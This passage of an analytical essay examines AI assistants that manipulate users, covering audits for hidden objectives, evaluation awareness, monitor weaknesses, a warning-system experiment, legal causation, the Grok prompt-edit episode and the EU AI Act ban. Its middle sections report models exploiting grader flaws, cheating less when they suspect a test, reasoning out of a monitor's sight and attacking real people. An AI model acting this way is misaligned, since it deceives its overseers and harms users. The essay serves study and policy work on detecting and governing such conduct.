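Averages can also hide a strong effect on a few people. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to treat badly only the 2 percent of users who were susceptible. Suppose the budgeting assistant raised its recommendations from 50 to 80 percent for 2 percent of its customers and treated everyone else honestly. The overall rate would rise by only 0.6 points, and auditors whose accounts resembled the general public would need about 109,000 conversations in each group to detect the change. If all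 their accounts resembled the targeted customers, they would need 36. Auditors would therefore gain far more from guessing who the targets are than from running a larger audit.

A difference between matched groups can have an innocent cause. For example, the model may describe the sponsored fund more favourably because it learned from clearer online documents about that fund. Auditors who compare 20 products should also expect about one apparent difference by chance. Test accounts have no savings to lose, so an audit can show that an app gives slanted advice but not that the advice changed what anyone did.

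### Searching inside the system

When an assistant picks up a hidden goal in training, there is no written instruction for investigators to read. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether they could still find such a goal. Researchers taught a model about flaws in the automatic graders that providers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also did other things that it believed the graders would reward, including some that its training had never reinforced. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

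The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the model with unusual prompts, and examined its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool for examining this activity is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it down into patterns that people can try to label.

The exercise was easier than a real investigation in one important way, because the researchers had taught the model about the graders with written documents that a team could find in the training data. If an assistant learned to push a fund because it earned a point for each deposit, there would be no such documents to find, although its scoring rule would be a strong clue. An outside auditor of the budgeting app would be in much the same position as the fourth team.

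Researchers have since used similar exercises for other problems. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic has meanwhile moved away from trying to explain everything that happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into ordinary text is showing promise. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

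Part of the reason for the change is that the easier methods may be getting worse. A monitor that reads only what a model writes can't catch a plan that the model never writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI sees the same trend in its own tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand well how effective they are.

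Much of this work concerns agents that break rules during long tasks, for example by attacking computer systems. Leaving out a fund's bad year is less conspicuous, and the internal activity of an adviser that does this may look much like that of an adviser trying to be brief. If manipulation is rare, a monitor that reads internal activity, like one that reads text, must almost never flag an honest conversation, or most of its alarms will be false.

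### When the assistant suspects a test

A clean audit is reassuring only if the assistant treats ordinary users the way it treats auditors. Models often suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

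A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure the difference with tools that read the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that these tools linked the suspicion to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The essay criticizes Anthropic for publishing little about how those choices changed. Without that information, nobody can tell how much the suspicion improved the model's behavior.

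In a small experiment described in the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers only one artificial task unrelated to advice. But if an AI adviser reacted the same way, auditors using obvious test accounts would see it at its most honest.

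Models can also mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in an AISI security test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

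If an assistant slants its advice to a test account, the audit has shown that it can do so, whatever it believed about the account. Balanced advice is less conclusive, since the assistant may have given it only because it detected the auditor. To reduce that doubt, auditors can give their accounts realistic histories and untidy questions, and compare the replies with transcripts that real customers volunteer. If the customers received worse advice than similar test accounts did, the difference would be worth investigating.

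### Warning people while they talk

An audit helps future customers, while the warning system *DISARM* was built to help people during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 Americans asked for advice from an assistant secretly instructed to push them toward a harmful belief. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the assistant's third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden incentive was behind it.

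People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the assistant's target on a 100-point scale, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. After the researchers allowed for differences between topics, the 95 percent interval for the gap was about 8 to 16 points.

The 12-point gap is a safer figure than the percentage. The researchers offered people topics on which their first ratings had been low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise the second time even if nothing happens in between. If this accounted for 3 points of the rise in both groups, the assistant would have moved people by 12.3 points without warnings and only 0.3 with them. The gap would still be 12 points, but the reduction would be nearly 98 percent.

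Some of the gap may exist because people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them don't want to admit that it changed their minds. The experiment also lasted a single session and required at least seven messages, so it can't show whether people would have left at the first warning, which might have protected them best.

The warnings changed how people judged the assistant more than how they talked to it. On a seven-point scale, people with warnings rated its advice 5.6 for bias, compared with 4.3 among people without them. Yet about 40 percent of the messages they sent contained no pushback, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the assistant's motives. People who pushed back less tended to move further toward the assistant's target, but this may be because stubborn people argue more and change their minds less.

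#### Where the warnings came from

The researchers could give accurate warnings because they had built the manipulative assistant. Before each reply, it had to write a private plan naming any tactic and hidden incentive it was about to use, and the interface took its warnings from that plan.

The researchers had first tried to find the tactics from the text alone. Two of them and an AI classifier independently labelled the same 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers' agreement with each other was moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49. The classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so they abandoned the classifier.

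The experiment therefore shows how much a warning can help when it is based on the manipulator's own records. The owner of the budgeting app has such records but no reason to share them. The provider of the underlying model may be able to see the system prompt and the model's written reasoning, and could use them to warn users, but it would be warning them about its own paying customer. Its warnings would also miss any tactic the model used without writing about it.

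### False alarms and general distrust

Every assistant in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so the experiment did not test how its warnings would affect conversations with an honest assistant.

In the earlier example, with 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, a detector would interrupt about 55 honest conversations for each manipulative one it caught. If people dismissed sound advice after a false warning as readily as they dismissed bad advice after a true one, the system could easily do more harm than good. Tagging individual replies would expose more honest conversations to false warnings. If a detector wrongly tagged 5 percent of honest replies, and its errors were independent, 40 percent of honest ten-reply conversations would contain at least one false tag.

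People might ignore the tags, and the DISARM researchers cite evidence that repeated warnings lose their effect. They also cite studies in which disclosing an adviser's bias backfired, because people gave the advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow it. People might also treat a reply without a tag as safe, although the detector in the example misses one manipulative conversation in ten and stricter ones miss far more. The researchers also worry that a warning system might reassure people that they can safely keep talking to a manipulative assistant. For severe cases, they suggest offering a clear way out, such as a different assistant or a source that isn't an AI.

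Warnings could also make people distrust assistants that have done nothing wrong. By the end of the experiment, after everyone had learned about the hidden goal, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the warnings. Some loss of trust is reasonable after dealing with a manipulative assistant, but a saver who distrusted every adviser would be no better at recognising a bad one and might miss good advice about her $1,000.

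A fair test of a warning system would therefore include honest assistants and a realistic rate of false alarms. As with the statement about commissions, the warnings would succeed only if they reduced the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice.

For now, it makes more sense to send uncertain alarms to auditors than to users. An auditor who receives 55 false alarms for every true one can look for patterns across a company's conversations and investigate them with matched accounts, while a user has to make a decision based only on her own conversation. Warnings to users could be limited to established facts, such as "The owner of this app earns a commission if you choose this fund." That warning requires no classifier and is accurate as long as the agreement exists. However, it requires an honest owner or someone with the right to demand the records, and it would not address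 a goal that the assistant had learned in training without the owner's knowledge.

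## Attributing manipulation: cause, origin and responsibility

Suppose an audit has shown that the budgeting app slants its advice toward the sponsored fund. The fund has since lost a third of its value, and the saver, now about $333 short, wants somebody to make up the loss. The audit does not settle her case, because three questions remain:

1. Cause: did the slanted advice bring about her choice?
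2. Origin: what gave the assistant its goal?
3. Responsibility: who has to answer for the result?

Cause, origin and responsibility are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Suppose an investment app's assistant, pursuing a hidden goal, pitches a fund to a customer, who then invests and loses money. If she had chosen the fund before she opened the app, its owner tried to manipulate her but did not cause her loss. If the assistant learned the pitch through training that rewarded deposits, it may have caused the loss even though nobody chose its goal. A company that neither wrote the goal nor knew of it may still owe her the money.

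### Whether manipulation caused one person's choice

Nobody can observe what the saver would have done if she had talked to an honest assistant instead. Trials compare groups, so we can only draw conclusions about one person from results for similar people.

In the purchase scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, people shifted to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of choices with the manipulative agent and 28.3 percent with the neutral one. Per 1,000 choices, that is 614 and 283 harmful shifts. Because the researchers assigned people at random, about 283 of the 1,000 choices made with the manipulative agent would have been harmful shifts with the neutral agent too. The manipulation therefore accounts for at least the other 331, or 54 percent of the 614 harmful shifts.

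The figure is a minimum because the manipulative agent may also have kept some people from a bad choice, for instance by pushing so hard that they backed away. If it did so in 50 of the 1,000 cases, only 233 choices would have gone wrong whichever agent was used, and the manipulation would have caused the other 381, or 62 percent of the 614.

In general, if a share *m* of people choose badly with manipulation and a share *n* without it, the manipulation caused at least

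(*m* − *n*) / *m*

of the bad choices in the first group. This is more than half whenever manipulation more than doubles the rate. American courts have used the same threshold in cases about vaccines and toxic substances, where a claimant must show that a cause was more likely than not. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it had probably caused any given case, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. The 1994 edition of a reference manual for federal judges gave the same rule.

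The manipulative agent multiplied harmful shifts by 2.17, so a participant who made a bad purchase would barely pass the test. The abstract's figures of 62.3 and 35.8 percent, which are probably mistaken, give a ratio of 1.74 and a minimum share of 43 percent. The participant would then fail, so a discrepancy of a few points would decide the case. Chance matters even more, because with fewer than 125 choices in each group, the 95 percent interval for the minimum share runs from roughly 36 to 67 percent. Accounting for each person having made three choices would widen it further.

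The share of harmful shifts caused by manipulation also depends on how many people would have chosen badly anyway. In the emotional scenarios, the rate of harmful shifts rose from 12.8 percent with the neutral agent to 42.3 percent with the manipulative one. This increase was slightly smaller than in the purchase scenarios, but manipulation still caused at least 70 percent of the harmful shifts with the manipulative agent, because so few occurred with the neutral one.

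#### What the calculation assumes

Applying the 54 percent figure to the saver's case requires several assumptions. One is that honest advice is the right comparison, although the app's owner may have had no duty to give her any. Another is that a harmful shift in the trial is comparable to her loss, although people who moved from one harmful option to another may have ended up no worse off.

The saver would also have to resemble the participants, who chose invented products for an imaginary user. Even among them, people with lower self-esteem shifted toward harmful options more often when deciding on purchases. The 54 percent average could include some people whom the agent almost certainly swayed and others who would have made the same choice anyway. Evidence about the saver herself can therefore outweigh the average. A message asking for somewhere safe to keep her money would make it more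 likely that the assistant caused her choice, while an application to the fund that she had half completed the week before would make it less likely.

Epidemiologists have a more basic objection to the way courts use such figures. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) writes that one of the most common errors among expert witnesses is to treat the share calculated from group data as the probability of causation in one case. Greenland and Robins explain that the two can differ because group data show only the excess cases, those that would not otherwise have happened. But an exposure can also help to cause a case that something else would have caused in its absence. Suppose the saver's brother would have talked her into the same fund a few days later. The trial method would not count her among the excess cases, since she would have ended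 up in the fund either way, even though the assistant's pitch led to the deposit she made.

A result below one half is therefore weak evidence for the defendant. If the minimum is 43 percent, the true share could still be 60 or 80 percent, so the result shows only that the claimant has not proved her case with these data.

The threshold also works badly for small effects on many people. If 40 percent of users would support a policy anyway and a chatbot's hidden arguments raise that to 41 percent, the arguments may account for as few as one in 41 supporters. No individual supporter could show that the arguments had changed her mind, but a regulator could establish the effect by looking at all the users together, without identifying who was affected. This kind of harm calls for a claim on behalf of the whole group.

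### Records that reveal where a goal came from

Investigators can't determine the origin of a goal from trial data, because people may respond the same way to a sponsored pitch and to an accidental by-product of training. Investigators need records, which different parties hold.

| Origin | Records that would reveal it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's instruction | Every version of the system prompt, when it was in use, and who wrote and approved it | Deployer; the provider may have a copy of what its model received |
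| Sponsor's payment | The contract, the event that triggers a fee, invoices, and a log of the products inserted | Deployer and sponsor |
| Text planted by outsiders | Retrieved pages as they stood at the time, and saved memories with their dates and sources | Whoever runs the assistant; the user can often see the memories |
| Training | The reward definition, training examples and ratings, saved model versions, and test results | Whoever trained the model, usually the provider |

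The payment terms matter because a commission on each deposit gives the app's owner a reason to push particular savers, while a flat monthly fee gives little reason to do so. A clause that forbids mentioning the agreement would show that both sides wanted it hidden.

The reward definition alone can mislead investigators. If a model learned to manipulate by imitating its training data, the objective looks harmless. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that understanding a system's incentives requires examining the entire training setup.

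An archive of prompts is of limited use unless someone can match a prompt to a conversation. In the saver's case, the log would have to record which model answered her, which version of the prompt was in use at that moment, and what memories or web pages the software added. Investigators could then rerun her conversation many times, with and without the sentence about the fund. If the slant disappeared when they removed the sentence, the sentence was its source. If it persisted, they would look next at the added text, and then at training.

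A rerun also requires the old model, but companies often withdraw models without telling users. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says researchers have begun to question this practice.

Some providers publish their own chatbots' system prompts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight companies in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not for their most advanced systems. Anthropic also promised to log changes to its prompts, but its published text omitted the descriptions of the model's tools and did not cover models that other companies use through its programming interface. The saver's app would run on such a model. A provider's openness about its own chatbot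 does not reveal the instructions that thousands of deployers write.

A deployer with a legitimate reason to keep its prompt secret could publish a fingerprint of each version, a short code that a standard program computes from the text. Changing one word would change the code, so a court that later obtained the prompt could check that nobody had rewritten it since. The fingerprint would not prove that the app had used that prompt, so the log of individual replies matters too.

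Keeping those logs creates a privacy risk, because they contain what people told the assistant about their money, health and families. Companies can keep prompts, contracts and reward definitions for years without storing anything about users. A shorter period would be easier to defend for conversations, with a copy given to the user, who has the best reason to keep one.

### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

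One public episode shows how much outsiders can learn without such records. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok provided them and then added a monologue on attacks against farmers (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a dog show photograph with the question "is this true?" and received a similar answer, according to Newsday (2025).

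Golbeck suspected a fixed instruction because chatbots normally vary their answers, while Grok's kept making nearly identical points. *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (NBC DFW, 2025) reported that CNBC got the same behaviour from several user accounts. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

People also asked Grok for an explanation, and its answers contradicted one another. On Wednesday its answers attributed the replies to an instruction, and one gave what purported to be the exact wording. By Thursday morning it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote harmful ideas. A later answer to Straight Arrow News, reported in *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa*, blamed a misalignment in its training data. A language model asked about its own behaviour produces a plausible explanation whether or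 not it has access to the cause. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* notes that in at least one conversation Grok cited users' posts and press reports as evidence. It was therefore partly repeating the theories of the people questioning it.

Landymore also described a rival theory from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, who guessed that the instruction had gone to a second program, which analysed posts and passed its analysis to Grok. If so, someone who obtained Grok's own system prompt would not have found the instruction in it.

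Late on Thursday, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company, the change violated its policy and bypassed the usual code review. It attributed the change to an employee but did not name the person or quote the offending line. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

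Outsiders could confirm that the replies had appeared regardless of the question and had since stopped. They had to rely on xAI's account of when and how the edit happened and what part the employee played. Once xAI published the prompts, people could read Grok's instructions from then on, but not the line removed earlier that week.

xAI's public history of Grok's system prompts has been incomplete. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found no such line in the published history. The company was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

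Because xAI had published its prompts for Grok, the *New York Times* could put 41 political questions to the model under the prompts used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 11, updates to the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. A version for businesses, without these editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers. Because the reporters changed the instructions and kept the questions the same, this is good evidence that the prompt caused the slant, although the version they tested through the programming interface may have differed from the one on X.

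In the same month, the new Grok 4 model, when asked what it thought about an issue, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. The published prompt could not have revealed or explained this behaviour, but a log of the model's searches would have made it obvious. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that it was Grok 4, built by xAI. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

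The May edit came to light because it was so clumsy. Velez and colleagues observe that a chatbot could instead emphasise some sources or arguments over others without users noticing. Had the edit been that subtle, nobody would have asked xAI for an explanation, and without outside pressure the company might never have published a prompt.

### Whether anyone answers for a tactic that nobody planned

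xAI blamed one employee, which addressed the edit's origin but did not settle who was responsible for it. The company decided who could edit the prompt and how easily they could avoid review. It could also easily have foreseen another unapproved edit, because in February 2025 Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI co-founder attributed that to an unapproved edit by a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

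A tactic learned in training is a harder case because no employee typed it. Sabour and colleagues complain that people often dismiss an AI system's fabricated claims as technical errors instead of treating them as deception. Philosophers have a more careful version of this excuse, the responsibility-gap argument:

1. People have to answer for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
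2. When a tactic emerges from training, nobody foresaw it and nobody controlled the replies that used it.
3. The assistant can't answer for the harm either, since it has no money to pay with and punishing it would achieve nothing.
4. So nobody has to answer.

The second premise requires too much foresight. A builder who leaves a pit uncovered knows that somebody might fall in, even without knowing who. Similarly, the owner who rewarded the savings assistant for deposits could not have foreseen a pitch that dwelt on last year's gain, though it was predictable that some pitch would bring in deposits at the savers' expense. Carroll and colleagues warned of learned manipulation in 2023, and later experiments with simulated users produced it, so a company that trains on user ratings today can hardly claim that the general danger was unknown.

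People had control over the assistant even though nobody chose its words. They chose its reward, decided to release it and could have switched it off. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems even as these become less predictable. One reason to agree is that the designers chose to release something they could not predict.

#### Ignorance, recklessness and payment

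Some companies do not know what their assistant has learned, but that is a poor excuse if a quick test would have revealed it. In the hypothetical audit of the budgeting app, 36 conversations about each fund were enough to detect a strong slant, and the owner could have run them in an afternoon. A duty to test would therefore make it possible to hold companies responsible in many of these cases. It would not cover all of them, because the models that learned to mistreat only 2 percent of simulated users passed the usual benchmarks. A company that had run every test an expert would have recommended at the time and found nothing would be hard to blame.

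Recklessness is a more serious charge because it requires awareness of the risk. Evidence might include a test result that managers ignored or a warning from staff. A former xAI engineer alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). The allegation concerns his dismissal and does not show that xAI knew of any manipulation. But such disputes can reveal internal warnings, which can establish what a company knew. If a rule punished only recklessness, a company could protect itself by discouraging staff from writing warnings down. The duty to test removes that advantage by making avoidable ignorance a fault too.

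A more radical reply rejects the first premise. Answering for a harm can mean accepting blame, explaining what happened, repairing the system or paying for the loss. Blame plausibly requires foresight, but a society can make whoever profits from an assistant pay for the losses its manipulation causes, even if they neither foresaw those losses nor were at fault. The company would then have a reason to look for tactics that nobody had yet thought to test for.

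But this liability for effects depends on proof of cause, so it would miss small influences spread over many people unless claims could cover whole groups. It also needs a way to identify manipulation, or an honest adviser would have to pay whenever a sound investment did badly. Some people will also feel that payment is not enough when a person has been used and nobody is to blame. They may be right, but the remaining gap is much narrower than the one in the argument's conclusion, because the saver would still get her money, an explanation and a repaired app.

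### Dividing blame between provider, deployer and sponsor

The saver may face three companies that each blame another. The sponsor never asked anyone to leave out the risks, the deployer never chose the assistant's words, and the provider supplied a general model that followed a customer's instruction.

Without the sponsor's commission, the deployer would not have given the instruction. Without that instruction, the pitch would not have been slanted, and if the model had not complied, there would have been no pitch. Since each contribution was necessary, asking what would have happened without it does not rank the three parties. It is more useful to ask who knew what and who could have prevented the harm most easily.

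In this case the deployer comes first on both counts. It knew about the commission, wrote the instruction, and could have protected the saver with one sentence of disclosure. The sponsor's share depends on the contract. A fund manager who demanded secrecy helped design the manipulation, while one who paid for ordinary, labelled advertising may have been misled as well. A sponsor who pays for each deposit and deliberately avoids asking how the app obtains them falls in between.

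The provider usually knows least about any one app, and it can't study every customer's business arrangements. Its share of responsibility grows if it has received complaints about the app, if it can see that a prompt tells the model to conceal a commission, or if its model readily follows such prompts. It can't excuse itself by arguing that the deployer would otherwise have used a competitor's model, because every provider could argue the same and all of them would then be excused.

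The order of responsibility depends on where the goal came from. If the assistant made the pitch because training rewarded it for deposits, most of the blame falls on whoever set that reward. That could be the provider, if it trained the model at the deployer's request and saw the results. If an outside business planted a recommendation in the assistant's memory, that business is the manipulator, and the companies behind the assistant are at fault only to the extent that they left a known weakness unfixed.

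Blame of this kind does not have to add up to 100 percent. A sponsor who insisted on secrecy is no less blameworthy because the deployer agreed to it. Shares of compensation, however, should add up to the $333 the saver lost, however many companies helped cause the loss. She has dealt only with the app and may not know that the fund manager paid for her deposit. It would be simplest for her to claim the whole sum from the app's owner. The owner could then recover shares from the other companies, which are far better placed than she is to argue over the contract.

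The owner also controls most of the records she would need, which gives a careless or dishonest company an incentive to keep none. One remedy would be for courts to presume that a missing record would have supported her claim. For example, if the owner could not produce the prompt in use when she asked for advice, a court would assume that it contained the instruction she alleges, unless the owner could show otherwise. A small firm might find the paperwork a burden, but saving a dated copy of each prompt takes almost no effort, and the firm could then clear itself by producing the file.

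## What the law and company rules prohibit

The saver might recover her $333 in court without proving that the app broke any rule on manipulation. Even if a regulator fined the app's owner, she might not receive any money. The rule closest to her case is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2, 2025. If she lived in the EU, the ban would cover much of what the assistant did, but her loss might be too small for the app to have violated it.

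### What the European ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if five things are true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Material distortion of people's behaviour is either the objective of the techniques or their effect. The distortion works "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
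4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to these words. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The ban covers providers and deployers, so it can apply to the owner of the budgeting app and to the company whose model the app runs on. It probably doesn't apply to the fund manager, because paying for deposits is neither supplying an AI system nor using one. The Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to forbid manipulation in the terms of use, but not to monitor everything its customers do. Research before release is exempt,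 except for trials in real-world conditions.

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. According to the Commission, a technique is subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects on them, which is close to the definition Franklin and colleagues favoured. The Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and "misdirection", which means drawing a person's attention to one thing so that they miss another. The savings assistant did this when it dwelt on last year's gain, although it seems odd to call a conversation subliminal when the saver could read every word.

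Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Neither kind has to be secret. The ban also protects people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it, so it could cover a companion app that openly guilt-trips its users.

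### Manipulation that nobody intended

The European Commission reads "purposefully" to include systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", although the word seems to require that somebody meant to manipulate. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says a model can learn manipulative techniques from training data that contains many examples of them. It says a model that learns from human ratings can also learn to manipulate people if doing so earns better ratings.

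The objective can also be an implicit one that the system itself pursues. The effect on people is enough for the ban to apply, even if nobody can show an objective. The ban can therefore cover an assistant that learned its sales pitch by being rewarded for deposits as readily as one that follows a written instruction.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider took appropriate precautions wherever significant harm was reasonably likely. The Commission does not explain what makes manipulation incidental. It would make sense to excuse an isolated pushy sentence but not a pattern that training rewarded. On that reading, the exemption would not cover the models that Williams and colleagues trained, because although they mistreated only 2 percent of their simulated users, they did so consistently.

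The provider of such a model could still argue that it had taken precautions, since the usual benchmarks would have shown no problem. A regulator would then have to decide whether a competent company would have tested the model on susceptible users. The guidelines refer only to professional diligence and industry standards, and industry standards for this kind of testing are still developing.

The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then resumes its bad behaviour. The Commission considers this a deceptive technique, and an especially dangerous one because it defeats human oversight. The ban would apply if significant harm was reasonably likely.

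### How much distortion and how much harm

Material distortion requires a substantial effect on behaviour. The Commission borrows the test from EU consumer law, where an authority has to show only that a practice is likely to change the decision of an average member of the targeted group, not that it changed anybody's decision. When a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, authorities may instead consider how it could affect a particular person. This matters when a system manipulates only a few susceptible users, because an average user would receive honest answers.

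Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. In deciding whether harm is significant, the European Commission suggests looking at:

- how severe it is
- the circumstances, including how repeated harms add up
- how many people it affects, and how intensely
- how vulnerable they are
- how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it

The Commission also writes that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in every case. This is hard to reconcile with counting how many people are affected. Suppose a shopping assistant with a hidden goal costs each of ten million users €3. Together they lose €30 million, but no individual loss is significant. If every victim has to suffer significant harm, the ban will miss the kind of manipulation software is best at, taking very little from each of a great many people.

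The causal link only has to be plausible or reasonably likely, a lower standard than the "more likely than not" that courts normally require for compensation. The provider or deployer must have been able to foresee the harm. Harm does not count if it comes from outside the system and the company could neither foresee nor control it, such as harm caused by a change in a user's private life that the app has no information about.

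### Three cases under the ban

The first case is the savings adviser, whose user has now lost a third of her $1,000. The second is a chatbot like the one in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, but released to the public by a company with a hidden instruction to argue for a political position. The third is the simulated couple from Rosenberg's café example, who praise a sponsor's car. The verdicts are estimates because no court has ruled on cases like these.

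| Condition | Savings adviser | Political chatbot | Couple in augmented reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market placement or use | Met | Met | Met, once someone sells or uses it |
| Prohibited technique | Probably met | Probably met | Met |
| Material distortion | Probably met | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Significant harm | Uncertain | Probably not met | Usually not met |
| Causal link | Plausible | Weak | Depends on the harm |

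The truth of every statement is a poor defence for the adviser's owner, because the Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The European Commission also counts a decision as informed only if the person understands the risks and benefits of the options, and the saver never heard about the fund's earlier loss. In a study by Sabour and colleagues, a hidden goal raised the rate of harmful shifts in purchase decisions by about 33 percentage points, so such an adviser could plausibly have a substantial effect.

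The owner has a better argument about harm, which is that a loss of $333 is small and the fund may recover. The saver can reply that the loss was large in her circumstances, because it was a third of her savings. The same loss would be trivial to a customer with $100,000 in the bank. She can also reply that the harm may not be reversible for her, because she needed the money for a car within the year and had told the assistant so. The owner could not easily call the fall in the market an outside event, since the fund had fallen by as much two years earlier.

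Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The guidelines' example is software that targets people in poor districts with advertisements for predatory loans and similar products. The ban would probably not protect the saver on the basis of modest savings alone, because it concerns groups such as people in extreme poverty. It also requires significant harm.

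The political chatbot hides its aim, but its measured effect was about 1 percentage point after eight weeks, which looks too minor for the ban to cover. A campaign could build a pushier chatbot, and the word "objective" in the ban might cover an operator who intended a large effect and failed. Harm would still be hard to show, because voting for a party for one-sided reasons does not injure the voter's health or finances. The Commission accepts that personal harms may combine with harm to society, but does not clearly say whether damage to democratic debate would be enough on its own.

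The couple in the café are the clearest case of deception, since pretending to be a real person is one of the Commission's examples. But the ban requires significant harm, which is hard to identify if the man buys a sound car at a fair price. The ban would apply if the couple talked him into a loan he could not repay. The system that lies most completely may therefore be the least likely of the three to violate Article 5(1)(a).

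### Whether the threshold is too high

The Commission explains the ban as a protection for autonomy and dignity, and writes that manipulation reduces people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". That is an objection to the process, whatever its outcome. But the significant-harm condition makes the outcome decisive. One can argue from this that the threshold is too high:

1. Manipulation wrongs people by taking over their judgment, even when it costs them little.
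2. The ban applies only when it costs them a lot, or is likely to.
3. So companies may manipulate people as long as they keep each person's loss small.

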